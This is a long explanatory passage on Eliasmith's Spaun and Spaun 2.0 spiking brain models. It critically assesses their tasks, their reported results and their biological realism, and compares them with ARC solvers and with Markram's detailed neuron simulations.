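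Spaun selects a rule in three stages. Neurons in the striatum, where signals from the cortex enter the basal ganglia, measure how well each rule's condition matches the current state of the cortex. The output stage, the globus pallidus internus, inhibits every rule except the best match. The thalamus then carries the effects of the selected rule back to the cortex. As soon as the state of the cortex changes, a different rule can become the best match.

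Recognising a digit takes four rules. When an A appears, the first rule marks the state memory (the part of working memory that records the current task) as waiting for a task number. The second copies the next digit into the state memory. The third responds to an opening bracket by connecting the information encoding system to working memory, so Spaun stores whatever comes next. The fourth connects working memory to the motor system when a question mark appears and the state memory holds a 1. Copying a digit in its original handwriting needs only one more rule, which sends the stored visual pattern to the arm through a different set of connections.

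### One list, from image to drawing

To have Spaun repeat the list 4, 3, 2, 6, the experimenters show it A, 3, an opening bracket, the four digits, a closing bracket and a question mark. Each symbol takes 300 milliseconds, so the first digit of the list appears after 0.9 seconds.

The visual hierarchy first compresses the image of the 4. The resulting vector still reflects how the writer formed that particular 4, which is useful for copying handwriting but irrelevant for remembering a list. The encoding system therefore maps it to a second vector, FOUR, which is the same for every handwritten 4. Working memory binds FOUR to the vector for position 1 and adds the result to what it already holds. The next three digits go through the same steps. After about two seconds, one group of neurons represents the vector

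$$\text{FOUR}\circledast P_1 + \text{THREE}\circledast P_2 + \text{TWO}\circledast P_3 + \text{SIX}\circledast P_4$$

When the question mark appears at 2.4 seconds, the basal ganglia select a different rule, and information starts to flow out of memory instead of into it. The decoding system unbinds position 1 from the memory, which gives a noisy version of FOUR. Motor processing matches this to a stored command for drawing a 4. The motor hierarchy expands the command into a series of points for the hand to pass through, and then into the forces that move the arm from one point to the next. When the arm has finished, the process repeats for position 2 and each later position until no items are left.

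The stored vector fades with a time constant of about five seconds, and each new item adds interference. If an item becomes too faint to decode, Spaun draws a dash and continues with the next position. In one of Eliasmith's examples, Spaun recalls the list 4 2 5 3 4 2 as 4 2 5 – 4 2. People who forget an item in the middle of a list can often continue in the same way.

### Completing a pattern from examples

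The cognitive scientist Robert Hadley set a problem that was supposed to be hard for neural networks. Someone learns that the right response to "biffle biffle rose zarple" is "rose zarple", and to "biffle biffle frog zarple" is "frog zarple". After one more example, people can respond correctly to "biffle biffle quoggie zarple", even though they have never seen the word "quoggie". Networks that learn by adjusting their connections usually need far more examples.

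Stewart and colleagues gave Spaun a version with digits. It received three pairs, 0094 → 94, 0014 → 14 and 0024 → 24, and then 0074 on its own. Spaun stores the first list of a pair in one working memory and the second in another, so each list is a single vector. The transformation system then looks for a vector $\mathbf{T}$ that turns one into the other:

$$\mathbf{V}_{out} \approx \mathbf{V}_{in}\circledast\mathbf{T}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathbf{T} \approx \mathbf{V}_{out}\circledast\mathbf{V}_{in}^{-1}$$

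Each pair gives a slightly different $\mathbf{T}$. A group of neurons connected to itself keeps a running average of these, and when the question mark appears, Spaun binds that average to the vector for 0074. The result resembles SEVEN in position 1 plus FOUR in position 2, and the arm writes 74. No connection weights change, so everything Spaun has learned from the examples is in the ongoing activity of those neurons.

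Some algebra shows why averaging matters. For the pair 0094 → 94, $\mathbf{T}$ is a sum of eight terms, one for each combination of an output digit with an input digit. Two of them match a digit with itself, the 9 with the 9 and the 4 with the 4. Both encode the rule Spaun needs, "move two places towards the front". Three of the other terms link the 9 in the output to the two zeros and the 4 in the input. Since 0074 has the same digits in those places, these terms add a 9 to the result when $\mathbf{T}$ is applied to it.

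Without neural noise, the candidates for the first digit of the answer would have these strengths:

| Examples averaged | 7 (correct) | 9 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0094 → 94 only | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| All three | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.3 |

So after one example Spaun should answer 94. That is a reasonable answer, because a single example fits the rule "always write 94" just as well as "drop the first two digits". After three examples, the digits that differed between them are weaker, but the shift they shared is still at full strength.

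Spaun uses the same circuit for its version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, a standard test of reasoning in which people complete visual patterns. A typical problem is 1 2 3; 5 6 7; 3 4 ?. Spaun's vector for each number is the vector for the previous number bound to a fixed vector called AddOne. The relation between 1 and 2 is therefore the same as the relation between 5 and 6, and binding it to FOUR gives FIVE. Spaun works out that the rule is "add one" and not, say, "repeat the digit", but its builders put the order of the numbers into the vectors, so it doesn't discover that 6 comes after 5.

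### How well Spaun performs

The examples below come from the 2012 paper, its supplement and a poster, Bekolay, Stewart and colleagues, in *Spaun*.

| Code | Task | Example | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | Copy a digit in the same handwriting | A 2 with a loop → a 2 with a loop | Sample drawings |
| A1 | Recognise a handwritten digit | 3 → 3 | 94% correct |
| A2 | Find the best of three gambles | Choose 0, 1 or 2, then receive 1 (reward) or 0 (none) | Choices follow the best option when it changes |
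| A3 | Repeat a list | 3 2 4 3 5 → 3 2 4 3 5 | 17 of 22 human means within the model's 95% interval |
| A4 | Count silently | Start at 3 and count 2 → 5 | 419 milliseconds per count |
| A5 | Answer a question about a list | Position 4 of 4 3 8 6 → 6 | Most errors in the middle of the list |
| A6 | Complete a pattern of symbols | 0014 → 14, 0094 → 94, 0074 → 74 | Sample runs |
| A7 | Complete a Raven's-style series | 1 2 3; 5 6 7; 3 4 ? → 5 | 75% correct, adjusted to 88% |

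**Recognition.** Spaun was tested on handwritten digits from MNIST, a widely used collection, using images it had not seen in training. The 2012 paper compares its 94 percent accuracy with about 98 percent for people, which would mean that Spaun makes about three times as many mistakes. However, the human figure comes from an experiment on a different collection, the USPS database, so the comparison can't show exactly how far Spaun falls short.

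**Copying.** For each digit, the modellers chose five handwritten examples and specified a drawing movement for each. They calculated connections that turn the visual vectors of these examples into the matching movements. Given a new 2, Spaun blends the known movements, so it can reproduce a loop or a slant without tracing the image. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that the copies are imperfect, but the drawings show that visual detail survives compression and can guide the arm.

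**List memory.** Spaun's errors on this task matter more than its successes because they resemble human errors. Like people, Spaun recalls the beginning and end of a list better than the middle. For each list length from four to seven digits, Eliasmith's team ran 40 instances of the model, each with different randomly chosen neurons, and compared the results with published data from people who saw digits in quick succession. The average human score fell inside the model's 95 percent confidence interval at 17 of the 22 list positions.

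The team calls this a good match, which is a little generous. If the model were exactly right, about 21 of the 22 human means should fall inside the intervals, or slightly fewer because the human means are uncertain too. The intervals are also wide. With 40 runs and 80 percent accuracy, an interval extends about 12 percentage points in each direction. But the team did not tune the memory to these data. The values of its two fitted parameters came from a separate experiment, so getting the shape of the curves right is decent evidence for the list memory. The same laboratory later built a larger memory model, which Gosmann and Eliasmith describe in *CUE*. It adds long-term memory and also reproduces the way people swap neighbouring items.

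**Counting.** To add 3 to 4, Spaun uses three working memories. One holds the current number, one the number of steps to take and one the number of steps taken so far. Spaun adds one to the current number and to the steps taken until it has taken all the steps, then writes the answer. The team tested five simulated individuals on counts of one to five. Each count took 419 ± 10 milliseconds, compared with 344 ± 135 for people counting silently. That human range runs from 209 to 479 milliseconds, so falling within it is not a demanding test. More impressively, nobody set the speed directly. It follows from the network's structure and from four time constants, which the team took from measurements of real synapses. Longer counts also vary more in duration, as they do in people, although Spaun varies much less than people overall.

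**Gambling.** In the three-armed bandit task, one option gives a reward 72 percent of the time and the other two 12 percent each. Choosing at random would earn a reward on 32 percent of trials. The experimenters changed which option was best twice during a run of 60 trials, and each time Spaun gradually came to prefer the new one. This is the only task in which Spaun's connection weights change. The published graph covers a single run, and the team gives no average score or human comparison.

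**Answering questions.** Spaun can say which digit is in a given position in a list, or where a given digit is. It answers the first kind of question by unbinding the stored list with a position vector, and the second by unbinding the same list with a number vector. Eliasmith's team asked ten simulated individuals about every position in seven-digit lists. There were no human data for this task, so the results are a prediction.

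**Patterns of symbols.** On Hadley's problem, Eliasmith reports an answer within 150 milliseconds of simulated time, well under the two seconds Hadley allowed. The paper and supplement show successful runs but give no overall accuracy. The runs establish that a spiking network can solve such a problem without changing its connections, but not how often Spaun does so. Choo's revision of the model later improved accuracy on both pattern tasks and on list memory.

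### The 88 percent on the reasoning test

Spaun got 75 percent of its answers right on the Raven's-style task, or 30 correct answers over 40 runs. Bekolay and colleagues report a score of 88 percent, which is not the share of correct answers, next to the human average of 89 percent and a chance level of 13 percent.

The reason for the adjustment is that the two tests have different formats. People taking Raven's test choose among eight possible answers, whereas Spaun has to produce an answer with nothing to choose from, which is harder. Eliasmith's team therefore assumed that whenever Spaun was wrong, it would have narrowed eight options down to two and guessed between them. Half of its errors would then have been correct:

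$$75\% + 0.5\times 25\% = 87.5\%$$

Some correction is fair, but the team offers no evidence for the one it used. If Spaun had guessed among all eight options when it was wrong, the adjusted score would be 78 percent. The raw score is also uncertain because it comes from only 40 runs. Its 95 percent confidence interval is 60 to 88 percent, which becomes 80 to 94 percent under the team's assumption.

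The human figure is also an average over only the 5 of the test's 36 problems that involve nothing but an induction rule, and Spaun received digit versions of that kind of problem. The experiment left out the other 31 problems and the work of interpreting the shapes. It therefore doesn't support Eliasmith's claim in the 2014 essay that Spaun performs about as well as a person of average intelligence, even if that claim is limited to Raven's test. Eliasmith also mentions a separate model, built on the same architecture, that takes the real test and scores about as well as an average person.

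### Comparison with real neurons

Spaun's neurons resemble real ones in some respects but not in others. The team analysed Spaun's spikes during a memory task with the software other researchers had used on recordings from macaques. In both, rapid fluctuations in activity, mostly in the gamma range, grew stronger while the list or item had to stay in memory. Neurons in the simulated ventral striatum also changed their firing between the waiting, approach and reward phases of a gambling task much as those of rats do. That match originally came from an earlier stand-alone model of the basal ganglia, which the team then extended for Spaun.

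The team also found that the visual hierarchy learned to respond to edges at various angles and positions, like neurons in a monkey's V1, the first visual area of the cortex. However, to save computing power, the version of Spaun that performs the tasks uses spiking neurons only for the last visual stage, the inferior temporal cortex. The earlier stages, including V1, are an ordinary artificial neural network with layers of 1,000, 500 and 300 units, plus some approximation of neural timing. Simulating them with spikes would have taken about 250,000 more neurons, a tenth of the model's size.

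Spaun's individual neurons are less convincing. One measure of irregular firing is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the intervals between spikes divided by their average. It is zero for a neuron that fires at perfectly regular intervals and about one for one that fires at random. Real neurons in these areas usually have a coefficient between 0.5 and 2.

| Simulated area | Mean coefficient of variation |
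|---|---|
| Inferior temporal cortex | 1.26 |
| Prefrontal cortex | 0.25 |
| Dorsolateral prefrontal and parietal cortex | 0.98 |
| Striatum | 2.83 |
| Globus pallidus internus | 1.48 |
| Ventrolateral prefrontal cortex | 0.40 |
| Supplementary motor area | 0.59 |

Eliasmith counts five of the seven areas as consistent with real brains, though only four of these averages fall within the range. The supplement also describes the measure as crude and notes that anyone who looks closely at the spikes can tell them from real ones, because they are too regular and too frequent. The high rates were partly a design choice. The team gave each neuron a maximum rate of between 100 and 200 spikes a second. Neurons carry more information when they fire often, so the model needs fewer of them. Earlier NEF models had reproduced realistic variability at realistic rates, but with more neurons than the team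 could practically simulate.

This weakens Spaun as a model of individual cells more than as a model of how brain areas work together. If the same functions still work with slower and noisier neurons, the neurons can be corrected and the architecture kept. The earlier models suggest that the functions would still work, but as of 2012 nobody had shown this for the whole of Spaun.

### What the model cost to run and extend

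Spaun needed 24 gigabytes of memory, and the team had access to only two computer clusters that could load it. Simulating one second took about two and a half hours, so the model ran 9,000 times slower than a brain. Processing a short list took most of a working day. A Raven's-style problem with 34 symbols lasts about ten simulated seconds before Spaun begins to answer, which takes more than 25 hours to compute. This probably explains why many of the tests involved so few runs.

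The number of neurons needed to add a task to Spaun depended on whether the task required new cortex. Eliasmith's team compared Spaun with and without the Raven's-style task and found a difference of only 900 neurons, all in the basal ganglia and thalamus. These neurons identify the task and reroute information between parts that Spaun already has. An additional working memory would take about 200,000 neurons, or 8 percent of the model.

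The figure of 900 supports the idea that a brain can get many abilities out of a few shared parts, but it comes from a favourable case, because the Raven's-style task uses the transformation system that Hadley's problem had already required. A task involving speech or a map of a room would need parts that Spaun lacks. A person also has to write the new rules, because Spaun can't learn a completely new task by itself.

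Spaun handles odd input well within its eight tasks. When the experimenters showed it four task codes in a row, it performed the last task. When they asked for the digit in position zero of a list, it gave no answer but performed the next task normally. It has almost no abilities outside those tasks. It can't move its eye or direct its attention, and its concepts are largely limited to the ten digits.

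Models with this many parts raise the suspicion that their builders adjusted them until the results came out right. Eliasmith replies that the parameters stay the same across all eight tasks, so nobody could have tuned them to suit one experiment. This is a good answer for the numerical parameters, but the builders also chose the parts, the vectors and the rules knowing which tasks Spaun would have to perform. Predicting the results of experiments that nobody has run yet is a better safeguard against such adjustment.

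### Two predictions

The first prediction concerns the question-answering task. Spaun makes more mistakes about items near the middle of the list than about those at either end, whether the question asks for a digit or a position. Eliasmith adds that the time Spaun takes to answer stays constant. Psychologists could check this with volunteers and a computer screen.

The second prediction is that the neural activity for a single remembered item should become less similar to the activity for a list containing that item as the list gets longer, with the similarity falling roughly exponentially. This is because Spaun adds every item to the same vector, so each item's share of the total shrinks as more are added. If working memory had separate slots instead, storing a second item would leave the first one's slot unchanged, and the similarity should stay constant.

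In 2014 Eliasmith wrote that tests of Spaun's predictions were under way, but no published experiment seems to have tested either one directly. Research on monkeys has come close to testing the second. When macaques memorise a sequence of locations, the activity of their prefrontal cortex can be described as a sum of patterns, one for each position in the sequence, spread across large and overlapping groups of neurons. Spaun's list memory has the same form. In *Oscillatory control over representational geometry of sequence working memory*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) linked these patterns to theta, a slow rhythm in the frontal cortex. The timing of spikes relative to theta was related to the position of the item the monkey was storing, and this relation broke down when the monkey made a mistake.

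These findings favour the view that brains bind items to positions, and they are evidence against slots with separate sets of neurons. They don't rule out slots, because independent patterns in the same neurons could also work as slots. Researchers would have to measure whether the pattern for the first item weakens when a second and third arrive to decide between the theories. Spaun also has no theta rhythm that controls binding, so if that rhythm is essential, Spaun's list memory would need a different mechanism even if the prediction about similarity is correct.

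## Spaun 2.0, and whether functional models lead towards general AI

Feng-Xuan Choo, who helped build the original Spaun, rebuilt it for a doctoral thesis, *Spaun 2.0*. The new version has about 6.6 million neurons and performs 12 tasks. Its overall layout is much the same, but Choo reorganised the program because adding a new part to the first version could be more work than rewriting the whole model.

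Accuracy rose on list memory and on both pattern tasks. Eliasmith (2023) adds in *How to build a brain* that Spaun 2.0 has better handwriting, recognises characters as accurately as people do and matches human recall for lists of any length. It also completes more of the kinds of pattern in Raven's test, though still not all of them. Every part of the model now consists of spiking neurons, including a small piece of the motor system that did not in the first version. The model has 20 billion connections, up from about 7.5 billion. A human brain has about 13,000 times as many neurons as Spaun 2.0.

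### Colour images and an arm that adapts

The first Spaun processed images of 784 pixels. Spaun 2.0 can process full-colour images of 256 by 256 pixels, or nearly 200,000 numbers each, and sort them into a thousand categories. In one task it is shown two photographs and writes 1 if they belong to the same category, such as two dogs, and 0 if they don't. Eliasmith concedes that the best non-spiking networks classify images better.

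Spaun calculates how hard to push at each joint of its arm, and those calculations go wrong if something the model doesn't account for pulls on the arm or makes it heavier. Spaun 2.0 learns to correct for this as it moves. Eliasmith showed the same controller running a real robot arm on a neuromorphic chip, whose circuits imitate spiking neurons. With an unfamiliar weight attached, the arm's reaches improved after a couple of attempts, and after 30 minutes of training it went straight to the target. This is real but narrow learning, since the arm could already reach before training.

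The model also runs much faster now. *Automatic Optimization of the Computation Graph in the Nengo Neural Network Simulator* reports timings for an intermediate version with almost 4 million neurons. One simulated second took 8,926 seconds with the standard software, 1,886 after the developers reorganised the calculations, and 66 on a graphics processor. On the graphics processor, a ten-second reasoning problem takes 11 minutes, whereas the original team had to wait more than a day. This is still far slower than real time, and Eliasmith's summary of *How to build a brain* names real-time simulation as the main thing the project needs from hardware.

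### How Spaun 2.0 follows an instruction

In the first Spaun, modellers had to build every task rule into the connection weights. Spaun 2.0 can also hold rules in working memory, as patterns of activity, so experimenters can give it a new rule by showing it symbols.

Two earlier models prepared the way for Spaun 2.0. In *Parsing Sequentially Presented Commands in a Large-Scale Biologically Realistic Brain Model* (Stewart and Eliasmith, 2013), a simplified Spaun read short commands such as "write three" or "if you see seven, write three", one symbol at a time. In *General Instruction Following in a Large-Scale Biologically Plausible Brain Model* (Choo and Eliasmith, 2013), a network of 318,870 neurons could memorise a set of rules, such as pressing button A for a 1 and button B for a 2, and then apply whichever one fitted.

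Take the instruction "if you see a 9, write an 8". The network has to store more than the words, because "if you see an 8, write a 9" has the same ones. It therefore binds each word to a vector for its role and adds up the results:

$$S = \text{CONDITION}\circledast(\text{SEE}\circledast\text{NINE}) + \text{VERB}\circledast\text{WRITE} + \text{NOUN}\circledast\text{EIGHT}$$

Because the symbols arrive one at a time, the basal ganglia first route each verb's vector to one memory and each noun's to another. Once a pair is complete, the network binds both words to their roles and adds the results to $S$.

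To use the instruction, the network first unbinds CONDITION from $S$, which gives a noisy version of SEE ⊛ NINE. It then unbinds SEE to get a noisy NINE, the digit it waits for. When the visual system produces a similar vector, the basal ganglia select the rule for carrying out the stored action. The network then unbinds VERB to get WRITE and NOUN to get EIGHT, and the thalamus opens the route to the arm.

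The noise is small enough for this to work. With 512-dimensional vectors and suitable role vectors, unbinding VERB gives a result whose similarity is about 1 to WRITE and about 0, give or take 0.06, to any wrong word, before counting noise from the neurons themselves. Binding three such instructions to positions, as Spaun does with the digits in a list, and adding them together would raise the 0.06 to about 0.13. With a dozen instructions, the noise would be a serious problem.

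This resembles how a computer runs a program. The weights contain a general procedure for carrying out instructions, and memory contains the particular instruction. A person can play a card game right after hearing the rules, before practice has changed much in the brain, so a mechanism like this is plausible.

Spaun 2.0 enters this mode when it sees an M. An instruction can link any image category to any digit, for instance "if you see a police car, write 8", or it can call up one of the other tasks. It can also refer to the result of an earlier step. Eliasmith calls these combinations "mental gymnastics" and shows this one, which takes about 30 seconds:

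| Instruction | What Spaun uses | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Find the pattern in 1 → 3, 2 → 4 | The two examples | Add 2 |
| Say what is in position 2 | The list 4 7 2 | 7 |
| Apply the pattern to the list | The first result and the list | 6 9 4 |
| Apply the pattern to the position in the earlier question | The first result and the number 2 from the second instruction | 4 |

The last step is the most interesting because Spaun uses part of a question it has already answered as a number in a calculation, and no modeller wrote a rule for that sequence. But the demonstration is a single successful run, so it gives little evidence of how long a chain of instructions could get before errors accumulate. The vocabulary is also fixed. An instruction can rearrange things Spaun can already do, but it can't make a model multiply without a circuit for multiplication.

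### Eliasmith's case for better AI

Eliasmith argues that animals differ from machines mainly in how flexibly they coordinate many skills. An animal uses one brain to see, remember, decide and move, and recombines these abilities as its situation changes. A model that explains how brains do this should therefore show engineers how to build more intelligent machines.

The argument depends on Eliasmith's view, described in the 2023 talk, that brains are controllers of the body, so a more complicated model ought to be a better controller. Many large models grow without gaining any abilities, which on this view suggests that something has gone wrong. Eliasmith also says that Spaun is "too tiny" to be the end point. It is meant to demonstrate methods for building such models and for extracting computational principles, some of which the company Applied Brain Research is trying to turn into products.

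When Eliasmith first made this case, the contrast between versatile animals and specialised machines was hard to dispute. It is much weaker now that a single language model can translate, write software and prove theorems. The second half of the argument also has a gap, because understanding how brains coordinate their skills would give engineers one design that works, but it might not be the best or the easiest to build. The case for Spaun depends on showing that its way of coordinating skills offers something that other methods lack.

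### The objections to designing functions by hand

Critics can point out that much of Spaun's intelligence came from the people who built it. A Nengo tutorial illustrates this kind of work with a model that steps through five states. The designer writes one rule for each step: if the current state resembles A, change it to B, and so on up to E, which leads back to A. The software then builds a basal ganglia and a thalamus that carry out the rules, so the neurons run through the sequence without having learned it themselves.

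A defender might reply that real brains don't start from nothing either. Evolution gave them distinct areas and long-range connections, and the modeller is standing in for evolution. This reply is fair for something like the visual hierarchy. It is less convincing for the task rules, since nobody is born with a procedure for Raven's test, and people have to work one out or learn it from others. Instruction following partly answers the objection, because an experimenter can set a new task without changing the connections, but a modeller still had to design each basic operation.

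A single spiking network can also learn several tasks through training instead of being designed by hand. *Multitask computation through dynamics in recurrent spiking neural networks* starts with random networks and trains them on examples, with an extra input that indicates the task. The tasks are simple ones that pair a stimulus with a response, well short of Spaun's chains of reasoning. Researchers then have to work backwards to find out how the trained network works, whereas Spaun's builders know what each part is for. For neuroscience, that may be a good reason to design by hand. For AI, the drawback of hand design is that progress depends on people analysing one ability after another, and they have not yet managed to analyse much of human competence, such as understanding a joke or judging whether a plan is sensible. It is a larger problem to work out how a simulated brain might acquire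 its knowledge instead.

Another complaint is that ordinary software can do everything Spaun does. A few lines of code will add 2 to each number in a list, and programs that choose among if-then rules have existed since the 1970s. Eliasmith answers that the point was to have one unchanged network of spiking neurons do all the tasks, with errors and delays like those of people. This is a good answer to a neuroscientist, but someone who wants human-level AI has no use for human-like errors and will ask what the network can do that ordinary software can't.

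Spaun also represents very little of the world. The first version represented little beyond ten digits. The second can distinguish a police car from a dog, but a police car is only a category that an instruction can attach to a number, and Spaun has no information about crime, roads or driving. The vectors are not the obstacle, since the same laboratory had already stored more than 100,000 concepts in a network of similar size. Other models built with these methods cover different abilities. *Exploiting semantic information in a spiking neural SLAM system* describes one that maps its surroundings while tracking its own position. *A Spiking Neural Model of the Mental Lexicon* (2026) deals with how people retrieve words when they listen and speak. But these are separate models, and the case for Spaun was that one brain should do everything.

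### What would count as a real test

The Neural Engineering Framework can implement almost any function, so a model built with it may succeed even if the brain works differently. Sharma, Aubin and Eliasmith (2016), in *Large-scale cognitive model design using the Nengo neural simulator*, reply that biology restricts the modeller's choices through measured synaptic time constants, measured neuronal tuning curves and known connections between brain areas. When modellers have to fill in missing details, their choices can become predictions for experimenters to check.

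These restrictions matter most for timing. Choo and Eliasmith's instruction-following model took 77 milliseconds longer to choose between two responses than to make a single known one, and 384 milliseconds for each silent count, both consistent with human experiments. A model with the right functions could easily have been ten times too slow, so the match is some evidence for the design. The evidence is not strong, because people vary so much that the original Spaun's slower counting was also consistent with human data.

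Even a perfect match would not settle whether functional models lead to general AI. It would show that the modellers had correctly broken down a dozen tasks, but not that anyone could do the same for the rest of human thought.

In *Why build a virtual brain?* (2017), the philosopher Matteo Colombo argues that brain-inspired computing needs general principles for making artificial systems as robustly flexible as living ones, more than it needs biological realism. Spaun's history fits this argument. *BioSpaun* (2016) made the model more realistic by adding more complex neurons, but it did not make the model more versatile. Instruction following made Spaun much more versatile while using the same simple neurons.

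Eliasmith would probably accept most of this, since finding computational principles is one of the project's stated aims. The disagreement is over whether building biologically constrained models is a good way to find them. One way to check is to implement the brain model's principles without the neurons and see how well they work on a hard problem.

### The same algebra on a harder reasoning test

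Joffe and Eliasmith (2025), in *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, did roughly that. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, is a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows usually about three pairs of grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver then gets a new grid and has to produce the matching output with every square correct. ARC's designer, François Chollet, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, so no two puzzles share a rule. This makes ARC a suitable test of the flexibility Eliasmith cares about.

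The solver uses Spaun's binding operation with vectors of 4,096 numbers, but no spiking neurons. It describes each object in a grid by its colour, its shape and the position of its centre. Positions need an extension of the list memory. Binding the base vector to itself to get position 3 amounts to raising each component of its Fourier transform to the power of 3, and nothing prevents the power from being 2.5. With one base vector for each axis, the point $(x, y)$ becomes

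$$\phi(x,y) = \mathbf{X}^x\circledast\mathbf{Y}^y$$

Nearby points then have similar vectors. Binding two of these vectors adds their coordinates, so one binding can move an object across the grid.

The solver works in three stages. In the first, it searches for the smallest set of actions that accounts for every output in the examples. It has six ways of dividing a grid into objects and eleven operations it can apply to them, such as recolouring, moving or filling in. In one puzzle, four corner pieces come together to form a hollow square. Moving the red piece a certain distance accounts for only one of the eight output objects in the two examples, but placing a piece at the upper right accounts for two, so the solver chooses the second description.

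The next stage works out when each action applies. For example, if the shortest stripe turns red and the tallest turns blue, a small neural network learns to predict the new colour from the shape. The solver tests each candidate property by leaving out one example at a time and checking whether the others predict the omitted one. The final stage applies the finished rules to the new grid.

| Test | Puzzles solved |
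|---|---|
| Sort-of-ARC (simplified) | 94.5% |
| 1D-ARC (simplified, one-dimensional) | 83.1% |
| ARC-AGI-1, public training set | 10.8% |
| ARC-AGI-1, public evaluation set | 3.0% |

The last two figures equal about 43 and 12 puzzles, each out of 400, while Joffe and Eliasmith put human performance at 85 percent. They call their results preliminary and stress that the solver beat GPT-4 on 1D-ARC with a tiny fraction of the computation. That is a real advantage, but GPT-4 was an old model by then. A version of OpenAI's o3 had already scored more than 75 percent on a hidden set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in December 2024.

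The solver does very well on puzzles that its eleven operations cover and badly on the rest. For instance, it allows each object only one colour, and it doesn't represent symmetry or count pixels exactly. Joffe and Eliasmith chose the operations by hand, and they acknowledge that such a set can't express every possible puzzle. The vector algebra seems to be a good way to represent objects and combine known operations, but it doesn't supply new ones, and Spaun 2.0's instruction following has the same limit.

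### Whether anyone has built a larger one

In 2023 Eliasmith still described Spaun 2.0 as the world's largest functional brain model, and no larger such model seems to have appeared since. Bigger systems exist, but they differ from Spaun in what they model or can do. *SpikingBrain2.0* (2026) describes a family of language models that use spike-like signals, and an earlier member of the family has 76 billion parameters. The developers convert existing language models to save energy and handle long texts faster, and don't try to reproduce the brain's areas. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) reports that simulations of a human hemisphere now contain millions of neurons and billions of synapses, which is about Spaun's scale, but researchers build them to study brain activity.

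Senden, Dalla Porta and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Whole-Brain Models*, find that most whole-brain models still perform no cognitive tasks, and that attempts to combine anatomy with cognitive ability remain scattered. They propose models that would meet four conditions: wiring based on measured connections, realistic activity over time, competence at several kinds of task, and outputs that researchers can compare with brain recordings and behaviour. Spaun does well on the last two. Its layout follows anatomy, but its connection strengths are calculated rather than taken from a map of a brain.

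The proposal also differs from Spaun in how the model acquires its functions. Senden and colleagues would first adjust a model until its resting activity looked realistic, then train it on tasks while keeping it within biological limits. Such training could replace some of the design work, judging by one of the smaller models they review. For that model, Weidler and colleagues gave a network the connections and relative sizes of areas in the primate frontal and parietal cortex and trained it by trial and error to manipulate objects. The part corresponding to the lateral prefrontal cortex specialised in abstract planning and the premotor part in sequences of movements, a division of labour that Spaun's builders had to specify themselves.

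## The case for simulating neurons in biological detail

Spaun's builders had to decide what each part of the brain does before building the model. Supporters of detailed simulation, above all the neuroscientist Henry Markram, start with the biological details instead. They argue that nobody yet knows enough to make those decisions, or to say which features of a neuron a model can safely omit.

On this view, any simplification risks leaving out something the brain needs. A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron has no branches or ion channels, so if thought depends on either, a network of these neurons will fail and its builders may never learn why. A modeller who includes everything experimenters have measured avoids this risk. Function should then emerge from the parts, as storms emerge in a weather simulation that contains only equations for air, heat and water. Once the simulated tissue reacts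 like real tissue, researchers can remove details one at a time to see which ones matter. They can also study drugs and diseases, many of which act on channels and receptors that simpler models don't have.

In a 2009 TED talk, Markram promised a simulation of the whole human brain within ten years, suggested that it might be conscious, and said a hologram would come and talk to the audience, according to Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong* (2015).

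### What a neuron's branches can compute

In a multi-compartment model, the voltage $V_k$ of each segment $k$ of the neuron follows its own equation:

$$C_k\frac{dV_k}{dt} = -\sum_c g_{k,c}\,(V_k - E_c) + \sum_j G_{kj}\,(V_j - V_k) + I_k$$

$C_k$ is the segment's capacitance, which sets how much charge it takes to change the voltage. The first sum runs over the types of ion channel. Each type pulls the voltage towards its own level $E_c$, with a strength $g_{k,c}$ that depends on how many of those channels are open. The second sum is the current that flows in from neighbouring segments, and $I_k$ is the current from synapses on this segment. Sodium channels open as the voltage rises, which raises it further, so the equations produce spikes without a separate rule for them.

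A branched neuron's response depends on where its inputs arrive, not only on their sum as in a point neuron. NMDA receptors at synapses pass more current when the membrane around them is already excited, so inputs that arrive close together on one branch reinforce each other and can set off a local spike.

Suppose a neuron has inputs A and B on one branch and C and D on another. Two active inputs on the same branch trigger a local spike that makes the whole cell fire, while two on different branches don't. The cell responds to A with B, or to C with D, but not to A with C or B with D. No point neuron can do this. Its weights would have to satisfy $a+b\ge\theta$ and $c+d\ge\theta$, where $\theta$ is the threshold, so they would add up to at least $2\theta$. But they would also have to satisfy $a+c<\theta$ and $b+d<\theta$, so they would add up to less than $2\theta$.

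Poirazi and Mel found in 2003 that predicting the output of a pyramidal neuron, the main excitatory cell of the cortex, takes a two-layer artificial network, with one layer for the dendritic branches and the other for the cell body. *Dendrites and Efficiency*, a review, adds that some dendritic spikes are largest when the input is just strong enough to trigger them and smaller when the input is stronger. A single branch can therefore respond to either of two inputs but not to both together, which is another thing a point neuron can't do.

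Each segment with its own ion currents takes about as much computation as a Hodgkin–Huxley neuron, so a cell with several hundred segments takes thousands or tens of thousands of times as many operations as a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. A detailed model also needs values that experimenters can rarely measure directly, such as the density of each channel in each part of the cell. The Blue Brain Project's modellers used an evolutionary algorithm to adjust these densities until the simulated cell responded to injected currents the way recorded cells did. Different combinations of densities can fit the recordings equally well, so even a very detailed model neuron is partly a guess.

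### IBM's cat

In November 2009 an IBM team led by Dharmendra Modha announced a simulation of 1.6 billion neurons and almost nine trillion synapses, which it described as the scale of a cat's cortex. The program ran on a supercomputer with 147,456 processors and won a Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in high-performance computing. Markram responded with an open letter to IBM's chief technology officer that called the announcement a hoax. He complained that IBM's neurons were single points with no branches and no realistic ion channels, so their number meant very little.

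"Cat-scale" was a fair description of the network's size, but many readers took it to mean that IBM had simulated a cat's brain. The network could do nothing that a cat does. IBM's later simulation of 500 billion neurons had the same weakness, and *BioSpaun* notes that its connectivity was far more limited than in the detailed models.

Markram said of Spaun, "It's not a brain model." He was right that a neuron count proves little, but he was objecting to Spaun's parts rather than to what the network could do. By that standard, a simulation with accurate neurons would count as a brain model even if it did nothing recognisable.

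### Blue Brain and the billion-euro promise

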